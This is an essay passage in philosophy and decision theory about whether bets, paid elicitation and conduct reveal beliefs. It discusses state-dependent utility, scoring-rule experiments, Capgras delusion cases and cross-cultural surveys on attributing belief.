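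In an even better test, she stakes no money. The observer offers her a choice between $100 if the claim is true and $100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, where 80 of the 100 balls are red. The prizes are the same and she can't lose anything either way, so risk aversion gives her no reason to prefer one option to the other. If she picks the urn, her credence in the claim is probably below 0.8. The observer can vary the number of red balls to find the point at which she switches. The test works because a choice that doesn't match her credence would lower her own estimate of her chance of winning.

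The urn doesn't help if she suspects that the observer knows something. Rabinowicz and Eriksson argue that a person's decision about a bet depends on her credence after the bet is offered, which may differ from her credence before. Suppose she is 95% sure (odds of 19 to 1) that the last train leaves at 11.40, and a stranger offers to sell her the $100 ticket for $80. If she thinks such an offer is ten times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, her odds should fall to 1.9 to 1, a credence of about 66%. She is right to refuse, even though she was telling the truth when she said she was almost certain. An observer can avoid this problem by choosing the claims in advance and setting the price by a random draw, so that the offer is no evidence about the timetable.

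Betting can even change whether the claim is true. Someone may be almost certain that she won't gamble this week, but know that she would lose a bet on it because betting is gambling. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* treats cases like this as examples of a general problem. An agent's willingness to bet on a claim depends on how likely she thinks it would be if she made the bet, which may differ from how likely she thinks it is now.

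### Stakes that change the belief

Kant's speaker realises that he might be wrong when he is asked to bet ten ducats. The bet may have revealed a doubt he already had, or it may have caused the doubt.

Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge: A Human Interest Story*, describes a stubborn man who takes what history books say for granted, including that the Battle of Agincourt was fought in 1415. He relies on the date when $50 depends on it. When the sum is $50,000, the shock makes him reconsider, and he comes to think the date is only probable. Because the stakes changed his belief, if he then refuses to rely on the date, an observer learns what he thinks after the offer and would be wrong to conclude that he doubted the date before it.

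Weatherson thinks that most people are more flexible than this man. On his account, to believe a claim is to be willing to take it as given when deliberating, and what people take as given normally depends on what they are deciding. They stop relying on a claim at predictable points, such as when the stakes are high. They feel no shock when this happens, and they easily go back to relying on the claim afterwards. He argues that in these cases the change in what matters to the person is itself a change in what she believes, though he is much less confident of this than of most of the book's claims. If he is right, she can believe the date for the purposes of a pub quiz but not a $50,000 decision. Both bets would then represent her beliefs correctly, and the observer would be wrong to look for one answer that covers both.

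A less radical explanation is that her credence stays at, say, 97%, but she requires a higher one before she will treat the date as settled. She resembles Bratman's climber, who believes that the ladder is stable and checks it anyway. This explanation also fits the ordinary use of "believe". Weatherson (2016) points out in *Games, Beliefs and Credences* that people believe many things they wouldn't bet on at absurd odds. If belief required a credence of 1, a rational person would have very few beliefs. So a speaker who says "I believe it" and refuses to pay $99 for the ticket hasn't contradicted herself, though her refusal would be harder to reconcile with "I am absolutely certain".

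A bet can also fail to show whether someone takes a claim for granted or only thinks it very probable. In another of Weatherson's examples, two baseball fans, Sully and Mack, each choose between two free bets. Bet A pays $50 if the Boston Red Sox win the World Series this year. Bet B pays $60 if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004, which was the Red Sox. Sully takes the 2004 result as given, sees that B can't do worse than A, and chooses B at once. Mack wonders whether the Red Sox won in 2005 instead, decides that 2004 is very likely, and also chooses B. They make the same choice, but only Sully treats the claim about 2004 as settled.

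### When money is worth more if the claim is true

A farmer thinks there is a 30% chance of drought. She will have $50,000 if it comes and $150,000 if it doesn't. If the value of an extra dollar to her is inversely proportional to her wealth, a dollar in a drought is worth three times as much to her as a dollar in a good year. She will then pay well over $30 for a small ticket that returns $100 in a drought, just as people knowingly pay more for fire insurance than their expected losses. Betting on an outcome to soften its effects is called hedging, and an observer who knows about the farm can allow for it.

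Economists use the term state-dependent utility when the value of money itself depends on what happens, even if the person's wealth doesn't. Suppose that Androvna's credence in her recovery is 0.3, and that money is worth three times as much to her if she recovers, because she will live to spend it. Someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if she recovers, at a price of x. If she recovers, she gains 1 − x, which counts three times over. If she dies, she loses x. Her expected gain in value is

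0.3 × 3(1 − x) − 0.7x = 0.9 − (0.9 + 0.7)x,

so she will pay up to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 0.56. For a $100 ticket, her top price is $56.25. The observer who applies the simple test will conclude that she expects to recover, when in fact she thinks it more than twice as likely that she will die.

If she mainly wanted to leave money to her children, and a dollar was worth three times as much to her in the event of her death, the same credence of 0.3 would instead give a top price of $12.50. In general, if her credence is c and money is worth k times as much when the claim is true, the price is kc/(kc + 1 − c). This is equivalent to multiplying the odds she assigns to the claim by k.

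| Credence in recovery | Value of a dollar if she recovers, compared with if she dies | Top price for a $100 ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | One third | $56.25 |
| 0.56 | The same | $56.25 |
| 0.30 | Three times | $56.25 |
| 0.125 | Nine times | $56.25 |

Comparing the ticket with a free draw from an urn doesn't help here. Androvna would be indifferent between a ticket on her recovery and an urn in which 56.25% of the balls were red, because the prize from the urn might come when she had little use for it.

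*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) gives an example in which relying on bets would mislead someone who needs advice. A foreigner asks a local expert who will win an election. She believes a certain candidate will win, but thinks his victory would be so disastrous that no payment could matter to her afterwards. Here k is zero, so she will pay nothing for a ticket on the result she expects. The foreigner would get the wrong answer if he relied on her bets instead of letting her tell him who she thinks will win.

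### Why more bets do not help

It might seem that an observer could solve the problem by watching Androvna make a large number of bets. But her choices depend only on the products of her credences and her values. If p₁ and p₂ are her credences in recovery and death, and u₁ and u₂ give the value of money to her in each case, she ranks options by

p₁u₁(x₁) + p₂u₂(x₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are the sums that she would have. Now take any other pair of probabilities, q₁ and q₂, neither of them zero. Replace u₁ with (p₁/q₁)u₁ and u₂ with (p₂/q₂)u₂. Every product stays the same, so a woman with these new credences and values would make exactly the same choices as Androvna, however many tickets the observer offered. Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind set out the problem in 1983, and Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, represent preferences with utilities that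 depend on events and subjective probabilities that are not unique.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the choice of currency alone can produce the difficulty. Suppose, to simplify their example, that a dollar will be worth 100 yen if a certain party wins the election and 150 yen if it loses. A trader values a dollar the same either way, and will pay as much for a ticket that pays a dollar if the party wins as for one that pays a dollar if it loses. This suggests that her credence in a win is 50%. But a yen is worth one and a half times as much in dollars if the party wins. An observer who offered her tickets in yen, and assumed that a yen was worth the same to her either way, would infer a credence of 60%. The observer can't tell from her bets which currency has a constant value to her, because they fit both assumptions equally well.

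Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, which economists commonly use to derive credences from preferences, gives a single set of credences because it assumes that the value of a prize doesn't depend on the state of the world. Robert Aumann objected to this assumption in a letter to Savage, using the case of a man, Mr Smith, whose wife needs a dangerous operation. Baccelli considers several ways Mr Smith might react to her death, including becoming more cautious with money. In that version, he thinks she has an even chance of surviving, but he values a sum of money at its face value if she lives and at its square root if she dies. If the prize is $100, he prefers a ticket on an event that has a one-in-ten chance and can happen only if she lives to a ticket on her death, because the first is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him and the second 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the prize is $9, he prefers the ticket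 on her death, because the values are now 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

An observer who sees this reversal can at least tell that something is wrong. The same would be true if Smith became an ascetic who regarded money as a burden, since he would then prefer a ticket on an impossible event to a ticket on his wife's death. Androvna's bets give the observer no such sign. Money is worth exactly three times as much to her at every level if she recovers, so her choices satisfy all of Savage's conditions and look just like those of a woman with a credence of 0.56.

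Karni, Schmeidler and Vind proposed adding information about what the agent would prefer if the probabilities were different. The observer could ask Androvna to imagine that a fair coin will decide whether she recovers, and say how much she would then pay for the $100 ticket. If she says $75, her price implies odds of 3 to 1 on an even chance, so money must be worth three times as much to her if she recovers as if she doesn't. The observer can then divide the odds implied by her actual price, 9 to 7, by three to get 3 to 7, which is a credence of 0.3.

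But a coin toss won't decide whether she recovers, so the observer has to rely on what she says she would pay if it did. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must similarly rely on more than choices. That is awkward for anyone who turned to bets because people risk nothing by merely saying what they believe.

The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, shows that if people instead choose in certain other ways when probabilities are unclear, their choices often identify both their credences and their values. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, argues against a view held by economists that the problem can be solved only when the agent can influence the outcome. Neither result helps an observer who has seen someone turn down a single bet and knows little else about her.

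### Paying people for honest reports

Experimenters who want to know someone's credence usually ask for a number and make the payment depend on it. The obvious payment rule encourages participants to exaggerate. Suppose a participant reports q and receives q dollars if the claim is true and 1 − q dollars if it is false. If her credence is 0.8, she would expect 0.68 dollars from reporting 0.8 and 0.80 dollars from reporting 1.

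A quadratic scoring rule removes this incentive by making the penalty grow with the square of the error. The version that Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, developed pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. When the participant is judging whether a claim is true, a common form of the rule gives her a chance of 1 − (1 − q)² if it is true and 1 − q² if it is false. If her credence is c, her overall chance of winning is

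c[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − c)(1 − q²) = 1 − c(1 − c) − (q − c)².

Only the last term depends on her report, and it is smallest when q equals c. Risk aversion shouldn't matter, because she either wins the prize or doesn't, and anyone who wants the prize should want the best chance of getting it. The table shows her chances if her credence is 0.8.

| Report | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Overall chance |
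|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The rule doesn't solve the problem of state-dependent utility. If the prize is worth three times as much to Androvna when she recovers, her best report is again 0.56.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report honestly under the rule by asking students at the University of Pittsburgh about a probability they had just been told. A computer chose a red or blue urn at random. Participants knew the chance that it would choose the red one, for example eight in ten, and reported how likely they thought this was, for a possible prize of $8. All of them read that an accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. One group also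 saw the exact chances of winning for each possible report.

In the group that saw the exact chances of winning, 41.5% of reports differed from the stated probability, and 85% of participants misreported it at least once in ten rounds. When the stated probability was not 50%, more than half of the reports were wrong, and most of the errors were towards 50%. Among participants who didn't see the exact chances, only 21.7% of reports were wrong, and the errors did not lean towards 50%. Another group started without this information but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them. Their error rate rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Many people therefore reported their credence less accurately once they understood how they would be paid for it.

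The table suggests why. Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 raises the chance of winning if the claim is false from 36% to 51%, and lowers the overall chance by only one percentage point, which is worth eight cents on an $8 prize. Several participants explained afterwards that a report of 50% guaranteed them a 75% chance of winning whichever urn the computer chose, which is again hedging, but within a single question. Some participants also had trouble combining the two chances. When the experimenters gave another group a calculator that did this for them, the error rate was 32.5%, and reports were no longer biased towards the middle. Participants' attitudes to risk didn't predict their errors.

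The effect can change the conclusions of other research. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on why men choose to compete for pay more often than women. When participants weren't given the details of the payment rule, their reports reproduced the original finding that men were more overconfident and that this helped explain why they competed more often. The gap in confidence disappeared when participants were given the details. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the pull towards the middle, but it reanalyses the original data, so it can't show whether people elsewhere would behave the same way.

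Payment can still help. Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which well-designed payments produced better reports than unpaid questions did. But *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes an online comparison by Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon, which found that the theoretical advantages of these payment rules don't always lead to better data than simply asking. In the Pittsburgh experiment, the most accurate reports came from people who knew that honesty would pay but not how little they would lose by misreporting.

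### Credence without betting

Some philosophers not only use bets to measure credence but define credence as a disposition to bet. In "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argue against this definition and related ones in terms of preference. They imagine a Zen monk who has opinions about how likely various things are but doesn't prefer any outcome to any other, so he has no reason to accept or refuse any bet. If credence were a disposition to bet, the monk would have no credences, yet he seems to have them.

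If the monk wanted money, he would be a different man and might also hold different opinions, so a defender of the definition can't safely equate his credence with the price he would pay in that case. The same problem arises with ordinary people. If money were worth the same to Androvna whether she lived or died, she would lack much of what makes her prognosis matter to her, and her credence might change too. What she would bet then may therefore not match the credence she has now. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that credence is a basic concept, which we understand through its role in a theory of rational belief and decision and can't reduce to anything simpler.

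Their argument seems right about the definition, but a bet can still be evidence of belief. A column of mercury isn't what temperature is, but it is a good guide to temperature for someone who knows what else can move it. Similarly, a bet is informative to the extent that the observer can rule out other reasons for accepting or refusing it. Few of those reasons remain when the prize is small, the claim doesn't affect the speaker's life and the price is set at random. Outside a laboratory, the observer has to rely on knowing the speaker. If a woman won't risk $80 on something she calls certain, that is a good reason to doubt her certainty if she bets on football every Saturday, but hardly any reason if she is a strict Methodist who has never bought a raffle ticket.

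## The husband who says his wife is an impostor

Some psychiatric patients repeat an extraordinary claim for years and seem to mean it, but do very little about it. People with Capgras delusion say that a double has replaced someone close to them, usually a parent, spouse, sibling or child, yet many go on living with the supposed double. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines a delusion, in part, as a false belief that someone holds firmly despite obvious proof to the contrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) lists several problems with this definition. One is that a delusion can be true, as when a man has the delusion that his wife is unfaithful and she really is. Philosophers also dispute whether delusions are beliefs. Capgras delusion is one of their main examples because it is monothematic, meaning it concerns a single theme, and the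 patient is often lucid about everything else.

### The patient DS

Hirstein and Ramachandran (1997), in *Capgras syndrome*, describe DS, a 30-year-old Brazilian man who fractured his skull in a traffic accident and spent three weeks in a coma. Over the next year he regained his speech and intelligence, and a short mental examination showed no obvious deficits. But he regarded his father, and to a lesser extent his mother, as an impostor. "He looks exactly like my father but he really isn't," he told the researchers, adding that the man was a nice guy. When they asked why anyone would pretend to be his father, DS was puzzled too, but guessed that his real father had hired the man to take care of him and pay his bills.

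DS's parents said he never treated them as impostors on the phone. His father once tried to cure him by announcing that he had sent the impostor to China and was the real father. DS accepted this and told the researchers that the other man had gone back to China. A week later, he said the impostor had returned.

Hirstein and Ramachandran measured how much DS's skin conductance rose when he looked at photographs, since people sweat slightly when a face arouses emotion. Each of six students responded more strongly, on average, to familiar faces than to strangers. In three sessions, DS showed no reliable difference, even though the familiar faces included his parents. He could still tell faces apart, and in 14 of 16 trials he correctly judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The researchers suggest that his injury disconnected the brain areas that recognise faces from those that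 produce an emotional response. He would then recognise his father's face, feel none of the usual warmth, and conclude that this must be someone else. Most people would find a less drastic explanation, so the researchers suspect a second injury to whatever normally rejects implausible explanations. They call the skin conductance result highly tentative, since it comes from one patient.

If they are right, DS arrived at his claim by trying to explain a strange experience. Many ordinary beliefs start the same way, which is some reason to think his claim is a belief too.

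### The case against belief

In *When Words Speak Louder than Actions*, Rose, Buckwalter and Turri (2014) set out the usual case against this conclusion before rejecting it. Beliefs respond to evidence, but nothing anyone tells DS changes his mind for long. Beliefs lead to sensible actions, but he doesn't run away from the impostors, call the police or look for his missing parents. Beliefs also lead to fitting emotions, but he is neither horrified nor deeply saddened. In *The Doxastic Status of Delusion and the Limits of Folk Psychology*, Porcher (2018) adds that most Capgras patients don't revise the rest of their world view to fit the delusion.

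The argument from evidence is weaker than it looks. Porcher describes Andrew Young and Katherine Leafhead's patient JK, who had Cotard delusion and said that she was dead. They asked whether she could feel her heart beat, and she said she could. When they suggested that this was evidence that she was alive, she replied that it couldn't be, because she was dead and still had such feelings. Her reasoning makes sense if she is already certain of her death. She seems too confident that she is dead, which is a strange reason to deny that she believes it.

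The argument from action assumes that anyone who believed what DS says would also suspect a crime, but DS had a different theory. Ramachandran's *The Unbearable Likeness of Being* describes a patient called Arthur, evidently DS, who says he doesn't think the impostor means any harm. If his father has paid a kind man to look after him, DS has no reason to call the police and a good reason to stay while he recovers from a brain injury. So he would probably live with his parents even if he believed his own story.

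His emotions are also a little less ordinary than the argument requires. He once asked his mother to promise that, if the real DS ever returned, she would still treat him as a friend and love him. The idea of doubles had apparently made him fear that he might not be the real DS.

Some of the puzzle remains, because DS had only a guess about where his father was, and if he believed it, we might expect him to try to get in touch with his father. In *Doxasticism and Delusion*, Noordhof makes a similar point about feeling convinced. A person who is convinced that the bridge they are crossing is about to collapse should at least become anxious and walk faster. If they stroll across, their feeling of conviction is hard to understand.

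### Other descriptions of the patient's state of mind

The most radical proposal is that the patient's words don't express any attitude that has content. Porcher quotes the psychiatrist German Berrios, who called delusions "empty speech-acts that disguise themselves as beliefs". That might be true of a patient who can't discuss what their claim means, but DS could say who the impostor was, why he might have come and where he had gone.

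Gregory Currie proposes that the patient imagines that his father is an impostor and mistakes this imagining for a belief. On some theories of self-deception, Androvna makes the same kind of mistake. People can imagine things they know are false without worrying about the contradiction or doing anything about it, so Currie can explain why DS stays at home. But Porcher objects that Currie doesn't make clear whether the delusion is the imagining or the mistaken belief about it. It can't be the imagining alone, because someone who merely imagines that their spouse is a double isn't deluded. If it is the mistaken belief, then the delusion is a belief, but one about the patient's own mind and not about the spouse.

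Andy Egan proposes that delusion is a mixture of belief and imagination, which he calls "bimagination". He argues that a state can have some features of belief without the others. It could arise as imaginings do but guide behaviour as beliefs do, or guide behaviour like a belief in some situations and like an imagining in others. This is plausible but explains little. If each combination of features deserves its own name, Porcher asks, why not simply say that delusion is an attitude with the features it has?

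Schwitzgebel treats DS as an in-between case, who has some of a believer's dispositions and lacks others, so he does not need to posit a new attitude. Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie use his account to argue instead that deluded patients do believe what they say. In their view, patients may have the right dispositions but be unable or unwilling to display them, perhaps because they fear that doctors will commit them to hospital if they act on the delusion.

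Tumulty replies in *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief* that only some explanations of inaction are excuses. Someone planning a surprise party won't say that the plans are going well while the guest of honour is in the room. The guest's presence excuses her silence, because she is still disposed to say it and will once the guest leaves. A man who took a vow of silence twenty years ago may have lost the disposition to speak altogether, so the vow explains his silence without showing that he is still disposed to talk.

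An observer can apply Tumulty's distinction by finding out whether DS would look for his father if he were sure that nobody would send him to hospital for it. If he would, his inaction so far is poor evidence against belief. If he would still do nothing, fear doesn't explain his inaction.

### Two sets of books

In 1911 the Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler observed that patients who called themselves kings, popes or redeemers mostly did ordinary work in the asylum. He described them as keeping two sets of accounts, one for the delusion and one for the world they shared with other people. Porcher's *Delusion and Double Bookkeeping* traces how Louis Sass revived the idea. In Sass's view, patients check the thoughts in the shared account against evidence and act on them in the usual way, but suspend those standards for the thoughts in the delusional one.

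Sass's main example is Daniel Paul Schreber, a German judge who spent thirteen years in asylums and wrote a memoir about it. Schreber was convinced that God was turning him into a woman so that he could give birth to a new human race. In legal proceedings, the superintendent of his asylum wrote that Schreber took his delusions as certain truth and as an adequate motive for action. Schreber agreed that he was certain of them but firmly denied that they were a motive for action. He said his so-called delusions concerned only God and the beyond, so they could never influence his behaviour in worldly matters.

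If Schreber was right about himself, he would never act on his conviction, and an observer who waited for him to do so would learn nothing. But anyone who doesn't want their words tested against their conduct could offer the same defence, so the observer needs an independent sign that the patient experiences two realities. Porcher quotes several patients who describe this in detail, including one who compares her life to two trains on parallel tracks.

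Most of these patients had schizophrenia, and it isn't clear that the idea fits someone like DS, whose delusion followed a head injury. Shaun Gallagher does apply it to a man who said that duplicates had replaced his house and family, but who happily ate the food his supposedly false wife gave him. In an interview, the man said he would find his story extremely hard to believe if someone else told it, and that he felt he was making it up. Gallagher thinks such patients move between an everyday reality and a delusional one. An observer could test this by asking the man about his wife at dinner as well as in the clinic. If he called her an impostor while he ate her food, it would be harder to say that he was in the everyday reality at the time.

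### Patients who act on their delusions

Many psychiatrists and philosophers accept the ordinary description of delusions as beliefs, though often irregular ones. Sullivan-Bissett (2024), in *Delusion*, describes them as beliefs that lack proper support and resist counterevidence. Bortolotti and Miyazono (2015) point out that people who agree that delusions are beliefs may still disagree about whether they are rational. Bortolotti has also argued that many ordinary beliefs fail to guide action, yet nobody denies that they are beliefs.

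Her defence has two parts. The first is that action requires motivation as well as belief, and psychiatric illness often reduces motivation. Some people with schizophrenia show little emotion or have difficulty turning what they want into a plan. Others are depressed and see no point in trying. Such a patient might believe his wife is an impostor but lack the motivation to act on it. This explanation fits some patients better than others, and nothing in Hirstein and Ramachandran's description of DS suggests that he was generally apathetic.

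Second, many patients do act on their delusions. Porcher cites a large 1993 study by Wessely and colleagues, in which 77% of patients with delusions had acted on them in the month before they entered hospital. The figure covers delusions of all kinds. It is probably higher than the figure for everyone with a delusion, since people often enter hospital because of something they have done. Förstl and colleagues reviewed 260 cases of delusional misidentification, the family of delusions that includes Capgras, and found physical violence in 18%. Some people with Cotard delusion stop eating, washing or moving. Ramachandran mentions a patient who was convinced his stepfather was a robot, and who decapitated him and opened the skull to look for microchips.

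It is hard to describe that man as merely imagining an impostor. But his crime is little evidence of what other patients believe, since those who live peacefully with the people they call impostors may be in a different state of mind. Their lack of violence is only weak evidence that they don't believe what they say, just as not investing in the friend's company was weak evidence against belief.

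A patient's failure to act is more revealing when the action would have been easy. Few husbands who love their wives would attack an impostor, but almost all would ask where their wives were. A patient who never asks therefore gives the observer a much better reason to doubt that he believes what he says than one who never becomes violent.

### Speech as one kind of action

The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus rejected the idea that belief is essentially assent to sentences. She argued that animals and very young children have beliefs but no sentences to assent to. Richard (2013) explains her alternative account in *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible*, in which to believe something is to be disposed to behave in ways that would be appropriate if it were true, given one's situation, wants and needs. In a passage Richard quotes, Marcus wrote that beliefs are supposed to guide "action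 in the large, not just speech acts".

On Marcus's view, saying that his wife is an impostor is just one of the many things a man who believed it would do, so an observer shouldn't give his statement special authority, but shouldn't automatically favour his other behaviour either. Marcus held that rationality depends on whether a person's attitudes and behaviour fit together. Someone who says she loves her partner but treats her badly is irrational, even if she has made no mistake in logic. A Capgras patient's words and conduct conflict in the same way, and an observer can't tell from the mismatch alone which to discount. Richard thinks there is something right in explaining belief through dispositions to behave, but that it is a mistake simply to define belief that way.

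If speech is an action, it can also have bad consequences for the speaker. A man who tells his wife every day that she is a stranger upsets her and strains his own household. He would have little reason to do this if he thought she was his wife, so his words are better evidence of what he believes than a polite compliment about a friend's company.

### How other people describe the husband

Philosophers who deny that delusions are beliefs, or are fully beliefs, often appeal to folk psychology, saying that the patients don't fit the ordinary stereotype of a believer. Rose and colleagues tested this claim in five experiments with American adults recruited online.

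The first experiment had 121 participants, who read about Don and Katherine, a couple married for ten years. After a head injury in a car accident, Don recovers almost completely, except that he tells his friends, family and doctors that an impostor has replaced Katherine. In one version he still lives, eats and sleeps with her and goes with her to the cinema, as a typical Capgras patient might. In the other he refuses to do any of these things. Some participants were asked whether Don believes that Katherine is an impostor, and others whether he thinks so "at least on some level". In every group, between 90% and 100% said yes. Don's behaviour made no significant difference, although with so few people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

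The second experiment had 202 participants. In every version of the story, Don goes on living with Katherine as before, but about a year after the accident he tells her that she is an impostor, not his real wife. Some participants read that he never said it again, and others read that he said it every day from then on. Each participant rated one statement about Don from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

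| Statement | He says it once | He says it every day |
|---|---|---|
| Don believes that Katherine is an impostor | −0.76 | 1.54 |
| Don thinks that Katherine is an impostor | 0.19 | 1.50 |
| Don believes that Katherine is his wife | 0.88 | −0.35 |
| Don thinks that Katherine is his wife | 1.40 | 0.68 |

When Don said once that Katherine was an impostor, participants tended to deny that he believed it and to agree that he believed she was his wife. When he said it every day, they tended to agree that he believed it, and they no longer tended to agree that he believed she was his wife. (The means of 0.19 and −0.35 don't differ significantly from neutral.) Rose and colleagues conclude that frequent assertion is a stronger cue to belief than a long record of other behaviour.

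The result shows that repetition matters a great deal. But a man who says something only once may have been angry or confused, or may have changed his mind. When Don repeats himself, participants therefore get evidence that he is sincere and that his opinion has lasted, as well as more speech to consider. The first experiment varied Don's conduct and kept his words the same, and the second did the reverse. None of the five experiments varied both, so they don't directly compare the effects of his words and his conduct.

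The table also contains a contradiction. When Don makes his accusation daily, participants agree on average both that he thinks Katherine is an impostor and that he thinks she is his wife. Different people rated the two statements, so in a third experiment Rose and colleagues asked 55 participants to rate both. Those who saw the word "thinks" again agreed with both on average (1.63 for "impostor" and 0.70 for "wife"). Those who saw "believes" averaged 0.96 for "impostor" and −0.50 for "wife". So people were willing to attribute contradictory thoughts to Don, but the evidence that they attribute contradictory beliefs to him is much weaker. Perhaps they use "thinks" for anything in his mind, including whatever leads him to sit down to dinner with her, and keep "believes" for what he would stand by.

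The fourth experiment offered imagination as an alternative, to check that people hadn't chosen belief only for lack of a better option. Of the 137 participants, those choosing between "at least on some level thinks" and "is just imagining" chose thinking 90% of the time. Among those choosing between "actually believes" and "just imagines", 63% chose belief. More than a third therefore preferred Currie's description to the ordinary one, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that folk psychology "unambiguously" treats these delusions as typical beliefs. Participants also said firmly that Don shouldn't believe his wife is an impostor given his evidence, so they weren't attributing the belief because they found it reasonable.

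In the last experiment, 120 participants read about an office worker who tells his boss that he is a foreign spy. Some read that he had a psychiatric disorder that caused delusions, and others that he had a passion for mystery novels. When he repeated the claim daily, agreement that he believed it rose from 3.53 to 5.43 for the deluded man and from 3.37 to 4.27 for the novel reader, on a scale that this time ran from 1 to 7. Participants took about eleven seconds to answer in both cases, which the researchers take as a sign that people weren't reluctant to attribute beliefs to a deluded person.

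Even when the novel reader calls his boss a spy every day, the average answer is barely above the midpoint of 4. Participants presumably suspected that he was joking or playing a game. People treat frequent assertion as strong evidence of belief only when they think the speaker is serious.

### The same story in twenty-two countries

In *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*, Rose, Machery and colleagues gave the story of Don and Katherine to 5,788 people in 22 countries, in 17 languages. The participants included students, internet users, Bedouin in Israel and members of the Nasa people in Colombia. They chose whether Don believes or does not believe that Katherine is an impostor. Among the 5,554 who had understood the story, 91% said he believes she is an impostor when he avoided her, and 80% said so when he lived with her as before.

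The researchers propose that people consider the evidence in a fixed order. If someone sincerely asserts a claim, others attribute the belief and disregard the rest of the person's behaviour. They consider that behaviour only if there is no assertion or they doubt its sincerity. The researchers call this a lexicographic ordering, after the way dictionaries order words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. They suggest that it may be a universal principle of folk psychology. If they are right, people ordinarily follow almost the reverse of the rule that conduct counts for more than words.

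The figures support a weaker claim. The share of people who denied that Don believed it rose from 9% to 20%, whereas it should have stayed the same if everyone disregarded his conduct. Conduct made a significant difference in 16 of the 26 samples. The gap was 27 percentage points in Mongolia and 34 in Guangzhou, China. In Guangzhou and Iran, no clear majority said Don believed it when his words and conduct conflicted. The researchers acknowledge that a minority, which varies in size between cultures, may not follow the rule.

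It isn't clear that the majority follow it either, because people who weighed both kinds of evidence could have given the same answers. Suppose an observer starts from even odds, and thinks that 60% of husbands who believed their wife was an impostor would keep saying so, compared with 2% of those who didn't believe it. The likelihood ratio is 30. The observer also thinks that 40% of the believers would carry on sharing her meals and bed, compared with 98% of the non-believers, a ratio of about 0.41. If the observer can multiply the two ratios, the result is about 12, which gives a credence of 92% that Don believes it. If Don refused to live with her, the second ratio would be 0.60/0.02, or 30, and the credence would be 99.9%. The observer takes Don's conduct into account in both cases but would choose "believes" in both, so a question with two possible answers doesn't show most of the effect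 of his conduct.

Another difficulty is that the 20% who denied the belief may have doubted that Don was serious, since people often judge by a speaker's actions whether they mean what they say. The researchers reply that people can often judge sincerity in other ways, such as from the context. They also informally asked 25 English speakers, who all said that Don was probably sincere. That is some support, but the researchers didn't ask the thousands of people who took part.

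The wording of the story may have helped too. The version where Don lives with Katherine as before introduces his behaviour with the word "Surprisingly", but it is surprising only to a reader who already assumes that he believes what he says. The researchers answer a general objection to their story by saying that a critic would have to explain exactly how it prevents conduct from influencing people. The word "Surprisingly" could be part of that explanation, and it would be easy to remove. The researchers also acknowledge that some linguists deny that every language has a word for belief, and they limit their claim to the standard translations.

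### What the surveys can settle

Both surveys are evidence about how people attribute beliefs. They can't show what DS believed, just as a survey about whether whales are fish can't show what whales are. But they matter to philosophers who define belief by its ordinary stereotype. If most people call Don a believer whatever he does at dinner time, sincere and repeated speech matters more to that stereotype than those philosophers assumed. The 2014 paper allows for philosophers who think ordinary practice should change, and for scientists who want to explain delusions without the ordinary concept of belief. It treats a large departure from folk psychology as a disadvantage for a theory, though not necessarily a decisive one.

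Porcher, who cites their results, would accept that drawback. He thinks the question of whether delusions are beliefs has distracted researchers from what causes delusions and what they are like for the patient. That may be the right priority for a psychiatrist who wants to treat DS. DS's parents have a more practical reason to ask what he believes, since they need to know whether he will one day leave to look for his "real" parents.

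The surveys are also less relevant to conduct that involves sacrifice than they seem, because participants never had to choose between Don's sincere words and a sacrifice that suggested he believed otherwise. In the version where his behaviour conflicts with his words, he only continues his old habits. Eating with Katherine requires no sacrifice if he thinks she is his wife, and although it may be a risk if he thinks she is an impostor, nothing in the story suggests that she is dangerous. He makes a clear sacrifice only in the other version, where he gives up his wife's company and his place in their bed, and there his conduct agrees with what he says.

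A different story could make them choose. Suppose Don inherits a large sum that only his real wife can collect for him, and he will lose it if anyone else tries. He tells the lawyer, as he tells everyone, that Katherine is an impostor, and then sends her to collect the money. Some people might still say he believes she is an impostor, but they would have to explain why he risked his inheritance on her being his wife.

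## People whose reactions contradict their judgments

In March 2007 a glass walkway opened at the Grand Canyon. It extends 70 feet from the rim, about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor, and visitors can see the drop through the glass. A newspaper reporter watched one woman grip the side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, afraid to move towards the transparent middle. Others walked out and bought a souvenir photograph captioned "I did it!!!" In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2008) asks how to describe the state of mind of people who walk out even though the sight of the drop frightens them.

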